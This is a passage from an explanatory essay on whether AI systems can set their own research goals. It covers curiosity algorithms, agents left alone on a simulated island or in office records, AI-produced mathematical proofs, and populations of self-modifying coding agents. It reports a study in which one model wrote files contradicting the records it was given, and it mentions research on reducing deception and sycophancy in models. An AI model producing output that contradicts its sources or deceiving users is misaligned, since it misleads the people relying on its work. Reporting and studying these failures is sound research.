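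An agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching static, whereas one rewarded for progress would watch a pendulum only until it had learned the pattern and could compress its observations no further. Schmidhuber applies the same idea to science, where Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that greatly compresses a long record of falling apples.

Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error, though. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, in which a language model revises written hypotheses about its surroundings. It did best when rewarded for prediction error, and a version rewarded for learning progress did worse because of problems estimating that progress.

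### PowerPlay

A curiosity reward directs the agent's attention, but it doesn't yield a list of distinct problems with solutions. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, designed an algorithm that does. It starts with a simple problem solver and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a new task together with a change to the solver.
2. Check that the old solver can't do the task, that the changed solver can, and that the changed solver can still do every earlier task.
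3. Keep the first pair that passes, add the task to the list, and start again.

Each task comes with a test of success, such as producing a certain output within a set number of steps. Early tasks may be trivial, such as copying an input to the output, but once the solver can copy any input, further copying tasks fail the check in step 2. Doing an old task faster or with less memory counts as a new task. When memory runs short, the solver has to reuse old code for new purposes, which tends to make its skills more general. Schmidhuber compares the process to Kurt Gödel's work in logic, where adding an unprovable truth to a system's axioms gives a stronger system that keeps all the old theorems.

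PowerPlay always takes the pair that is easiest to find and check, so a long run of easy tasks can delay the hard ones. Schmidhuber also expects new tasks to become harder to find as the list of skills to preserve grows. None of the three steps checks whether anyone wants the answer. He accepts that the self-chosen tasks might not help the solver with a problem from outside, and might even slow it down. He suggests that people regularly insert their own tasks to push the system in a useful direction.

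### Agents that set goals and practice them

Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer come from developmental robotics, which models machines on how children learn. They call their agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". In their survey, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation of what the agent is aiming for, paired with a function that measures whether it has got there.

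For a robot arm that moves a block around a table, the representation could be a pair of coordinates, say (30, 40), and the function could return 1 if the block ends up within two centimeters of that point and 0 otherwise. A goal can also be a sentence, such as "grow any blue object", with a trained classifier to judge success. The agent then goes through a cycle:

1. It observes its surroundings and samples a goal.
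2. It acts, with the goal as one of the inputs to its neural network, and records what happens.
3. It reinterprets the record. If the arm aimed for (30, 40) but left the block at (10, 25), the attempt becomes an example of how to reach (10, 25).
4. It scores the attempts with its own functions, trains on them, and updates how it represents and selects goals.

Counting a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did reach makes learning much more efficient, because almost every attempt reaches something. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes how an agent that sets its own goals builds its own curriculum, moving from easier goals to harder ones until it has mastered every achievable skill. It then stops, so even an agent like this can run out of things to do in a small world.

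Agents vary in how much they choose. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if designers supplied the representation, the range of possible goals and the measure of success. If designers define a robot arm's goals as points on a table where it can move a block, the arm can pick any point but can never decide to spin the block. More advanced agents learn some of what designers would otherwise supply.

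The label also depends on what counts as part of the agent. At the start of each episode, Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, chooses how to weigh outside rewards against curiosity rewards. Its designers treated the mechanism that makes this choice as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues note that if the mechanism counts as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic with no change to its code. By the same reasoning, SIMA 2 sets its own goals if the Gemini model that proposes its tasks is part of it. A more informative question is what standard the goal-setting part follows and who can change that standard.

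### Curiosity about someone else's question

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, want to reserve the word "curiosity" for language-model agents that meet certain conditions, which they call commitments. There are five:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output don't count.
2. The predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
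3. The agent chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. The agent is curious if it works out which experiment it would learn the most from, runs it, revises its hypotheses, and uses them to plan the next experiment. Thinking up many hypotheses and testing them in arbitrary order is only sampling.

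Amayuelas and colleagues explicitly count an agent as curious if it meets the first four commitments, even if it designs experiments "within a human-provided domain", and they treat the fifth as marking a further, open-ended kind of curiosity. A drug-discovery agent assigned to malaria could be thoroughly curious about malaria, so letting it switch to another problem needs a separate argument beyond the benefits of curiosity. The fifth commitment covers two levels of self-direction, since an agent could meet it by proposing a new problem area (level 2) or a new measure of success (level 3).

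By this standard, FunSearch and similar systems fall short of the fifth commitment because people define their searches, even if the results are inventive. WorldLLM meets the first four. AutoDiscovery comes closest to all five. It records the confidence a language model assigns to a hypothesis before and after a test on real data, and it rewards large changes. Nobody gives it a research goal, but people supply the datasets.

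The wider claim that today's agents explore by chance rather than from curiosity depends partly on the definition. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that a model may meet the first two commitments just by reading its growing context. For systems whose workings are hidden, they propose behavioral tests, such as erasing an agent's saved notes to see whether its predictions get worse.

### Agents with nothing to do

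If language models already had the drive that this argument requires, they should do something worthwhile when nobody gives them a task. Three studies have tested this with agents working alone.

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with instructions to be curious and to propose a task whenever the user had none. It proposed a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and a temperature converter, all common exercises in its training data. It repeated itself partly because it failed to record what it had already done. Saving each task with its actions and outcome gave the most varied results, though the study gives no counts.

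In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used a far stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. They gave each of 13 agents a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it there for 30 hours. The opening message was just "Begin". Every hour the island and the conversation reset, but the agent kept its notes.

The agents built towers, climbed, bowled with the rock, and arranged cubes into constellations. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. The agents also learned, as Cloos and colleagues found when they gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 identical agents that had never seen the island. The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-cube towers, and an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough produces more. Eight of the experienced agents built more than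 two such towers, compared with two of the newcomers. When asked to put objects on the highest point, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 there and the newcomers 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building one tall tower.

Six agents discovered that a cube thrown in mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and flies much higher. The designers didn't know about this rule, which a coding model had added to the simulator unasked. When the researchers erased the technique from one agent's notes, the time it needed to land a cube on the highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. This is the best evidence for the case so far, because nobody could have assigned the agents to look for a rule that nobody knew was there. However, the rule is a quirk of one simulator and is useful nowhere else.

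The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform.

The agents also didn't keep themselves going. They often ended their turn, and each time they received an automatic message to continue with whatever they wanted to do. Without the hourly resets, they tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours. The main runs included a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored, but five agents without it took up about the same range of activities, so the disposition seems to come from the model's training. Not all models share it, since agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower.

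An office setting gives an agent less to play with but more useful work to do. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) put ten models into folders of invented public-service records covering a city budget, hospital staffing, a course catalog and water monitoring. Each folder contained pending decisions, gaps in the data and other problems that an agent could act on. Of the 2,400 runs, 1,800 used an open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want." and lasted up to 50 turns.

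| Result | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| Read the records | 96.9% |
| Produced a file or a task of its own | 18.7% |
| Wrote nothing before time ran out | 80.3% |
| Wrote something specific that matched the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted them | 1.4% |

With an explicit request for a summary, 86 percent of runs produced something, although only half of them read the records first. At best, about one open-ended run in ten produced anything an office could use.

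The idle agents had often found the problems. For the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could compare directly, 72 percent of open-ended runs mentioned at least one pending decision or gap, but 4.3 percent did any work on one. Telling the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing hardly changed this. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but the setup gave it no way to ask for one.

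Most of these models were small or old by late 2026, so the averages are weak evidence about the best current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested only with the extra prompt, worked on a problem in 87 percent of its runs, but it also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35 percent. The folders also never changed, whereas new reasons to act keep arising in a real office.

### Whose goals, and who has to ask

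Designers wrote the reward in every curiosity algorithm described here. *Driven by Compression Progress* argues that the drive should be "prewired", because learning it from scratch would waste computation. An agent with such a drive can have great freedom at level 2 but none at level 3, because it can't decide that saving bits is no longer worthwhile.

A defender can reply that evolution built curiosity into humans, yet we still consider Darwin's questions his own. That is a fair answer about ownership, but it also implies that a drive from outside can keep producing new questions, so the system doesn't have to choose its own standard. People do seem able to revise what they find worth knowing, though, which an agent with a fixed reward can't do. The island agents had no curiosity reward during their runs, but they used a model trained on human writing, and they spent their free time on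 basketball, bowling and Orion.

It is less clear that a system needs a lasting drive to originate questions, because systems can often do so on request. Fujimura's agent, for example, wrote its candidate questions on instruction. PowerPlay needs no drive inside the solver, only a surrounding program that keeps searching for the next task, and Schmidhuber notes that the program could assign this search to the solver as another task. The automatic message on the island served a similar purpose. A timer, a record of past results and some measure of progress may provide all the drive a system needs.

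A scheduled request could miss an oddity that turns up in the middle of other work. One island agent landed on a ledge that should have been too high for it. It removed a supporting block, retried the jump, and used the difference to estimate how high it could climb. Nobody would have thought to request that experiment beforehand. But the agent had nothing else to do, and Cloos and colleagues didn't test whether an agent with a job to finish would have stopped to investigate.

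They also compared 30 hours of free time on the island only with no time there. A third group could have spent the 30 hours on tasks that people set, and a fourth on experiments that the model proposed whenever a timer prompted it. If the fourth group had done as well as the free agents, asking the model to propose experiments would be enough. All the runs in the study cost about $8,000 in model fees, so adding these groups would be affordable.

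## The case that human-set objectives are enough

The island agents chose their own activities, but people gave the systems behind AI's best-known discoveries both a problem and a test of success. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argue that maximizing even a simple reward requires many abilities if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel that maximizes the food it eats has to recognize nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried food, and anticipate what other squirrels will do. It doesn't need a separate reward for each ability. By the same reasoning, a hard problem chosen by people can push a system to invent whatever ideas the solution requires.

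### Winning at Go and chess

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators but turned out to be strong. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. It had first learned from human games and then practiced against itself.

Its successor AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules, and improved through a loop:

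1. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
3. After the game, training adjusts the network toward the search's choices and the actual result. The improved network plays the next game.

Within about a day of training, AlphaZero surpassed a champion program in each of chess, shogi and Go. In chess, it sacrificed pieces for long-term pressure in ways that grandmasters found new and began to study. Its reward depended only on whether it won, drew or lost. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and the fixed objective kept producing harder problems, though always within the same game.

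### Evolving programs

Few research problems come with an opponent, but many come with a way to score an answer. Google DeepMind built FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) for such problems. People write a program that scores candidate solutions, and the system then repeats four steps:

1. Pick some good programs from an archive and show them to a language model.
2. Have the model write a changed version.
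3. Run the new program and score the result.
4. Store it in the archive if it is good enough, and start again.

These systems' archives borrow from quality diversity. FunSearch divides its programs among separate populations so that one early success can't take over the search. AlphaEvolve combines such populations with ideas from MAP-Elites. Both designs therefore reflect part of Stanley and Lehman's argument, but the systems still have a target.

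AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that case for 56 years. The earlier method needed 49. It came from applying twice a technique that Volker Strassen introduced in 1969, which multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. People chose the matrix size and the score. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code that searched for multiplication methods, so it influenced how the search was done as well as the result.

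### A list of 4,000 problems

A year later, language models no longer needed a score for partial success. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an internal model that the company began training on August 28. By September 21, it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

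On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 math problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000. According to OpenAI, 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions, which is about 234, or 6 percent of the 4,000. Most of the results needed only one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

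The model also did not need a lasting drive of its own. In July, an earlier OpenAI model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was more than 50 years old. The conjecture states that in any network that cannot be split by removing a single link, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. For example, the loops around a cube's six faces pass along each edge twice. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the decisive instruction was to tell the model not to give up. The idle agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's office folders had neither an instruction like this nor a problem like the conjecture to work on.

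AI also found answers that people did not expect. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He predicted that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and for 80 years he seemed to be right, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* recounts. An OpenAI model proved him wrong in May 2026. The October release included an answer to a question about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls it the opposite of what most people expected.

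### The Unique Games proof

The same release contained a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Imagine a connected map on which every town must get one of k colors. Each road has a rule that, for any color at one end, permits exactly one color at the other. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the color of one town determines all the rest and there are only k colors to try. Khot conjectured that a few unavoidable violations make the problem drastically harder. With enough colors, it should be NP-hard to distinguish a map where 99 percent of the rules can hold from one where no coloring satisfies more than 1 percent. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.)

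Specialists badly wanted to solve the Unique Games Conjecture themselves. In September, rumors of an AI proof reached Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Hardness proofs of this kind usually rely on a redundant code, which spreads a possible solution over many symbols so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few. The choice of code matters a great deal. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, read the model's paper on the night of the release and texted her husband, Aaronson, who published her messages. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was recursive and resembled neither of the established choices, the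 long code and the short code. She still thought a more natural code might work.

Her reaction is good evidence that a fixed goal can lead to a new concept, since nobody had asked for a code. It is weaker evidence that people can learn from the result, because she couldn't read the paper without AI help and had to ask Astra, one of OpenAI's public models, to piece together a key claim scattered through it. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, so outsiders usually can't tell how much direction the model received.

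### Why matrix multiplication costs what it does

Strassen's discovery also raised the question of how few operations are needed to multiply very large matrices. The answer is expressed as an exponent, ω, where multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. For n = 10,000, an exponent of 3 means about a trillion operations, 9/4 means a billion, and 2 means 100 million (ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous). No method can go below 2, because the product has n² entries. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) writes that decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.371, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

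OpenAI's model reached an exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication on October 2 by a new route, starting from how polynomials multiply. People learned from this proof within weeks. Rafael Pass found an independent version, and three other mathematicians extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. They also proved that this type of argument cannot do better than 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote the method out as an explicit algorithm.

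On November 24, OpenAI released the model's proof that no method of any kind can beat 9/4. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4.
2. One could then use it to shrink a network of tiny components that tests whether all the words in a list are different.
3. One could repeat the shrinking again and again.
4. A separate argument shows that such networks can't get smaller than a certain size, so the algorithm can't exist.

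The assigned question was about matrices, and the model answered it through lists of words. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through two checkers without errors.

### A partnership on the Riemann hypothesis

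The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). An earlier AI result had shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from that line (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), compared with the trivial limit of 1/2.

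Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a full proof on November 20. He had hoped since his student days to attempt the problem, and he worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's model, for about six weeks. He chose far more than the question. His model was an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a related theorem about curves over finite number systems. In simplified form, Stepanov bounded the number of points N on a curve by building a polynomial of degree D that vanishes m times over at each of them. A polynomial can vanish at most D times in total, so

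N ≤ D/m

With a degree of 1,000 and ten vanishings per point, there can be at most 100 points. Repeated vanishing makes the bound strong, but detecting it involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he directed the search to the corresponding situation in number theory. There, he and Claude tried to imitate repeated vanishing with theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. Claude proposed linking many lifts in a chain, with about √X links for a sum over prime powers up to X, or about 1,000 when X is 1 million. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians. He also said that Claude moved well ahead of him near the end, in an area of mathematics he had not mastered.

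The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was first released as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, searched them for hidden assumptions, ran two independent checkers, and found no errors. A much shorter version followed five days after the first. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on the Lean files for thirteen steps. So mathematicians could be certain of the theorem before any of them could explain the whole proof.

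### Alignment research

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so evidence from another field matters. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to make small open models less prone to ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

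A sycophancy test is a weaker check than a proof, because a model can improve on the test without improving in every conversation the test was meant to represent. The failures were also well understood in advance, as the title indicates. The agents found better fixes for known failures, which is different from noticing a new one. Benchmarks of research taste, in which models pick the more promising of two proposals, come closer to measuring that ability.

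### What people supplied

| Case | Who chose the problem | What counted as success | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Google DeepMind | Winning | Moves and style of play |
| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices | Google DeepMind | A correct method with fewer multiplications | The code that searched for methods |
| Unique Games | Khot posed it, and OpenAI assigned it | A proof | A new code |
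| Exponent of 9/4 | Open since Strassen, and OpenAI assigned it | A proof of the exact value | The detour through lists of words |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it, and Alpöge took it up | A proof in Lean | Much of the argument, after Alpöge had picked the analogy |
| Alignment failures | Researchers at Anthropic | Lower measured failure rates | The methods |

In every row, the system had wide freedom at level 1, while people controlled levels 2 and 3. Even level 1 involves choosing problems, though. A long proof contains hundreds of intermediate claims that nobody assigned, so the model has to decide which ones are worth proving. It can judge them by whether they help solve the assigned problem.

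Stanley and Lehman could reply that these goals had become modest by 2026, since earlier mathematicians had laid the stepping stones. This would be a strong reply. The Riemann proof draws on so many published theorems that Rubinstein's guide includes a census of them, and Alpöge took his central analogy from Stepanov. Knowing in advance which goals are within reach is still hard, but it matters less when each attempt takes little effort. OpenAI didn't need to know which of 4,000 problems the model could solve, because it could have the model try them all. A research director can now do something similar, provided that a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

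That condition excludes a lot. A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid, but people have to make sure the formal statement is the one they meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed this for its formal proofs, which covered 42 percent of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Checkers also don't measure whether a true statement was worth proving.

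### Problems that machines find

Posing a good problem requires seeing why its answer would matter. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a certain kind of polynomial always has one variable with a large influence on its value. They cared because they had proved that this would rule out a broad class of quantum speedups, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. An AI proved the conjecture in 2026, but Aaronson and Ambainis had already found the link to quantum computing that made it worth proving. Khot's conjecture also mattered for its consequences, such as limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate a family of optimization problems.

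Computer programs produced fruitful conjectures long before 2026. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated inequalities about networks, and the mathematician Fan Chung proved one of them in 1988. The program kept a conjecture if it held for every network in its collection and gave a sharper bound than earlier conjectures for at least one of them. People wrote that rule, so a system could produce a useful question without having a standard of its own. However, the inequalities all had much the same form.

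In the most telling case from 2026, OpenAI's model proved that its word-list networks can't shrink too far, using a bound that happened to apply to ordinary computer circuits too. The bound shows that the number of components needed to test whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the list. Earlier bounds for such problems had grown only in proportion to the list, and researchers had sought a faster-growing one since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New Scientist report that the paper did not flag this result. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University spotted it after publication. Go Check Yourself then formalized the step from the model's networks to ordinary circuits.

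Zamir concludes that people must still decide which ideas matter. The model's failure to flag one bound can't establish that, since it had been given a question about matrices and might have flagged the bound if asked to list results of independent interest. Riemann came upon his hypothesis while studying how primes are distributed, and he put aside the search for a proof as "dispensable for the immediate objective". But he still wrote that the hypothesis was very probably true and that one would wish for a proof. A goal set by someone else would not have prevented the model from leaving a similar remark.

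In the Riemann proof, too, people recognized what was valuable. OpenAI had published an AI argument in number theory even though another of the company's results was strictly stronger. Alpöge saw in the argument a version of Stepanov's method without the repeated vanishing, so he credits OpenAI's mathematicians with good taste for including it. A program that kept only the strongest result would have discarded it.

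Founding a new field is harder to assign than any of this. Someone could instruct a model to do it, but success would depend on what other researchers did with its ideas over the following decades. The nearest evidence so far covers a few months. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, lists five papers by human authors that built on the model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. One shows that the sum-product conjecture, a well-known claim about how sets of numbers behave under addition and multiplication, is false for real numbers.

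## The case that novelty comes from populations and institutions

Other researchers built five papers on the unit-distance disproof, finding uses for a result that a model had produced while working on a problem it had been assigned. Some researchers think lasting novelty usually arises this way. In their view, a group such as a set of competing species, a market or a scientific community keeps inventing because its members respond to one another, without any one member having to aim at novelty.

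### How rivals change the task

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is a line of stones around the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into ordinary Go, which people have studied for millennia.

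When two players compete, each improvement by one creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call this sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the players generate it themselves. Neither player needs curiosity, because even a player who only wants to win has to try something new once the old strategy stops working. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". A population can therefore keep producing new problems (level 2) while every member pursues the same fixed goal.

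Competition can also lead players back to strategies they have already used. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player always chooses rock, the opponent learns to play paper. The first player switches to scissors, the opponent to rock, and soon both are back where they started. Programs that learn by playing against themselves avoid this by practicing against many older versions as well as the latest one. In a game as small as rock-paper-scissors, however, breaking the cycle also ends the novelty, because both players settle into choosing each move a third of the time. Competition keeps producing new strategies only if the players remember the old ones and the game has many more to find.

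### Memory that outlives its members

Leibo and colleagues think humans escaped such cycles through their unusually long cultural memory. Useful inventions spread and let the population grow, and the larger population competes harder for resources, which prompts more invention. Drawing on Joseph Henrich's work, they add that large groups are less likely to lose a skill through the death of one master artisan. If each expert independently has a 10 percent chance of dying before teaching anyone, a skill with one expert has a 10 percent chance of disappearing, while a skill with three experts has a 0.1 percent chance.

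Artificial agents can accumulate culture too. Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, found that reinforcement-learning agents did so over successive generations when their training balanced learning from others with learning alone. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents developed new languages and passed some of them on to agents that could not have developed them alone. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, so transmission spread an ability but still needed capable inventors.

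Edward Hughes, who co-authored both the autocurriculum paper and the 2024 argument about superintelligence, bases a research program on this idea. In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, he calls cultural evolution "the fastest known intelligence generating algorithm" and a path to AI that is both safe and generally capable. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he argues that societies already raise children, who are new intelligences, safely through education, institutions and norms.

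Cultural evolution was fast partly because it began with brains that genetic evolution had taken billions of years to produce. The comparison with children also has limits. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent.

### A society of language models

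Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents have to survive. Each run began with 20 agents, all using the same language model, on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents lost one unit of energy per step, regained energy from food, and lived at most 100 steps. They could send messages, give or steal energy, reproduce, and leave notes that others could read and edit. A run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps.

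The researchers tested eight versions of this world five times each. In the standard version, they told the agents that they had "no set goal" and could choose their own. Three other versions each changed one thing.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average length of run (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | Gave only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
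| Creative | Urged agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Unreadable notes | Hid notes once an agent had written them | 2,251 | 3.29 |

When agents were not invited to choose goals, populations lasted about as long, but each agent wrote fewer than half as many notes, and the notes built less on earlier ones. When every agent was urged to innovate, they wrote busily but neglected food and reproduction, and the population soon died out. A population seems to need motivated members, but it can fail if all of them put novelty first.

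Shared memory also mattered. Populations that couldn't read their notes survived longest but hardly built on earlier work. In the standard version, the longest chain of notes, each drawing on the one before, averaged 175 links. One chain began with records of first meetings and proposals for joint projects. It led to a formal protocol for sharing energy and then to a master plan that also used other agents' maps of food.

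These results are suggestive at best. Another language model judged which notes were new and which earlier notes they drew on, and it rated only about 0.2 percent of notes in the standard version as highly novel. Notes could influence other agents but not change the physical world, so no agent could invent a tool.

### Pooling experience among coding agents

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, tested shared memory on more practical work. Their coding agents rewrite their own tools and instructions, while the underlying language model stays fixed. In earlier systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent passes improvements only to its own descendants. Weng and colleagues' program lets lineages learn from one another by repeating four steps:

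1. Score every agent in an archive by multiplying its success rate by the square root of its novelty. Novelty is calculated as in novelty search, with four neighbors and with the tasks an agent solves as its behavior.
2. Take the two highest-scoring agents and pool their records, including past code changes and a failed attempt at a task.
3. Have each parent study the whole pool and produce a modified copy of itself.
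4. Test the copies and archive those that work.

An agent that solves 60 percent of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.6 × √0.09 = 0.18. One that solves 50 percent and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.20, so it ranks higher despite solving fewer tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 71.0 percent. The best agent from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents solved 56.7 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent, respectively. The best agent on SWE-bench combined the experience of 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

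In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) extended the pool to the whole population. Their program still modifies selected parents, but first a language model compares how all the earlier agents handled the same task. On one task, six of 17 agents had succeeded, ten had submitted nothing, and one had submitted only tests. Earlier attempts to fix this by allowing more retries had not worked consistently. The comparison drew attention to the code that ends an attempt, which never checked whether the agent had produced a solution, and the program added that check to the next agent.

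With the same models and number of generations, Yan and colleagues' method reached 72.1 percent on SWE-bench and 96.7 percent on Polyglot, while Weng and colleagues' method reached 68.9 and 90.8 percent. On Polyglot, supplying a separate summary of each agent's record without comparing them helped much less.

They also measured how far the best agent fell short of its group. Counting a task as solved if any agent in the population solved it, the population solved 84.2 percent of the SWE-bench tasks that guided evolution under Weng and colleagues' method and 85.0 percent under the newer one. The best agent trailed its population by 14.2 percentage points under the older method and 10.0 under the newer one. On Polyglot, the gap shrank from 14.4 points to 0.6. Comparing the whole population's records helped single agents do more of what the group could already do, but it barely widened the range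 of tasks the group could solve. People had also set the tasks and tests in advance, so both studies are better evidence for accumulation than for endless novelty.

### Institutions that back rival approaches

Groups also invent rules. On a shared pasture, each herder gains by adding animals, even though the combined herds will ruin the grass. One herder can't prevent this by holding back, but a rule with penalties can. Someone then has to enforce the rule, and everyone would rather leave that to others, so the solution creates another problem. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such sequences of problems and solutions could keep producing new institutions indefinitely.

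Funding bodies can create variety that no individual researcher would choose. Suppose there are two ways to attack a disease, one with a 60 percent chance of yielding a drug and the other with a 30 percent chance. A scientist who wants to succeed picks the first. If everyone does, and teams using the same approach succeed or fail together, the field's chance of finding a drug is 60 percent. If a funder pays some teams to try the second approach, and the two approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 percent.

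Törnberg proposes institutions of this kind for AI researchers. People would set collective goals and allocate resources to them, while agents would develop hypotheses, explore competing approaches and coordinate their efforts. Rewards would depend on independently validated progress, whatever the method. Journals would accept any sound finding and use its importance only to decide how much attention it gets. Negative and incremental results would then stay on record, much as a search archive keeps stepping stones whose use is not yet known.

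Törnberg also warns that rewarding progress toward goals can encourage agents to neglect unexpected discoveries or to improve a measurement without advancing the science. Törnberg suggests leaving room for open-ended exploration and letting people revise the goals. The proposal incorporates part of Stanley and Lehman's criticism of objectives but keeps the choice of standards (level 3) with people. The funder must still decide how much to spend on exploration before knowing what it will find.

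Nobody has yet shown that these arrangements work for AI agents. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents different rules and comparing the results. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies five of the proposal's seven principles.

### Whether AI narrows the search

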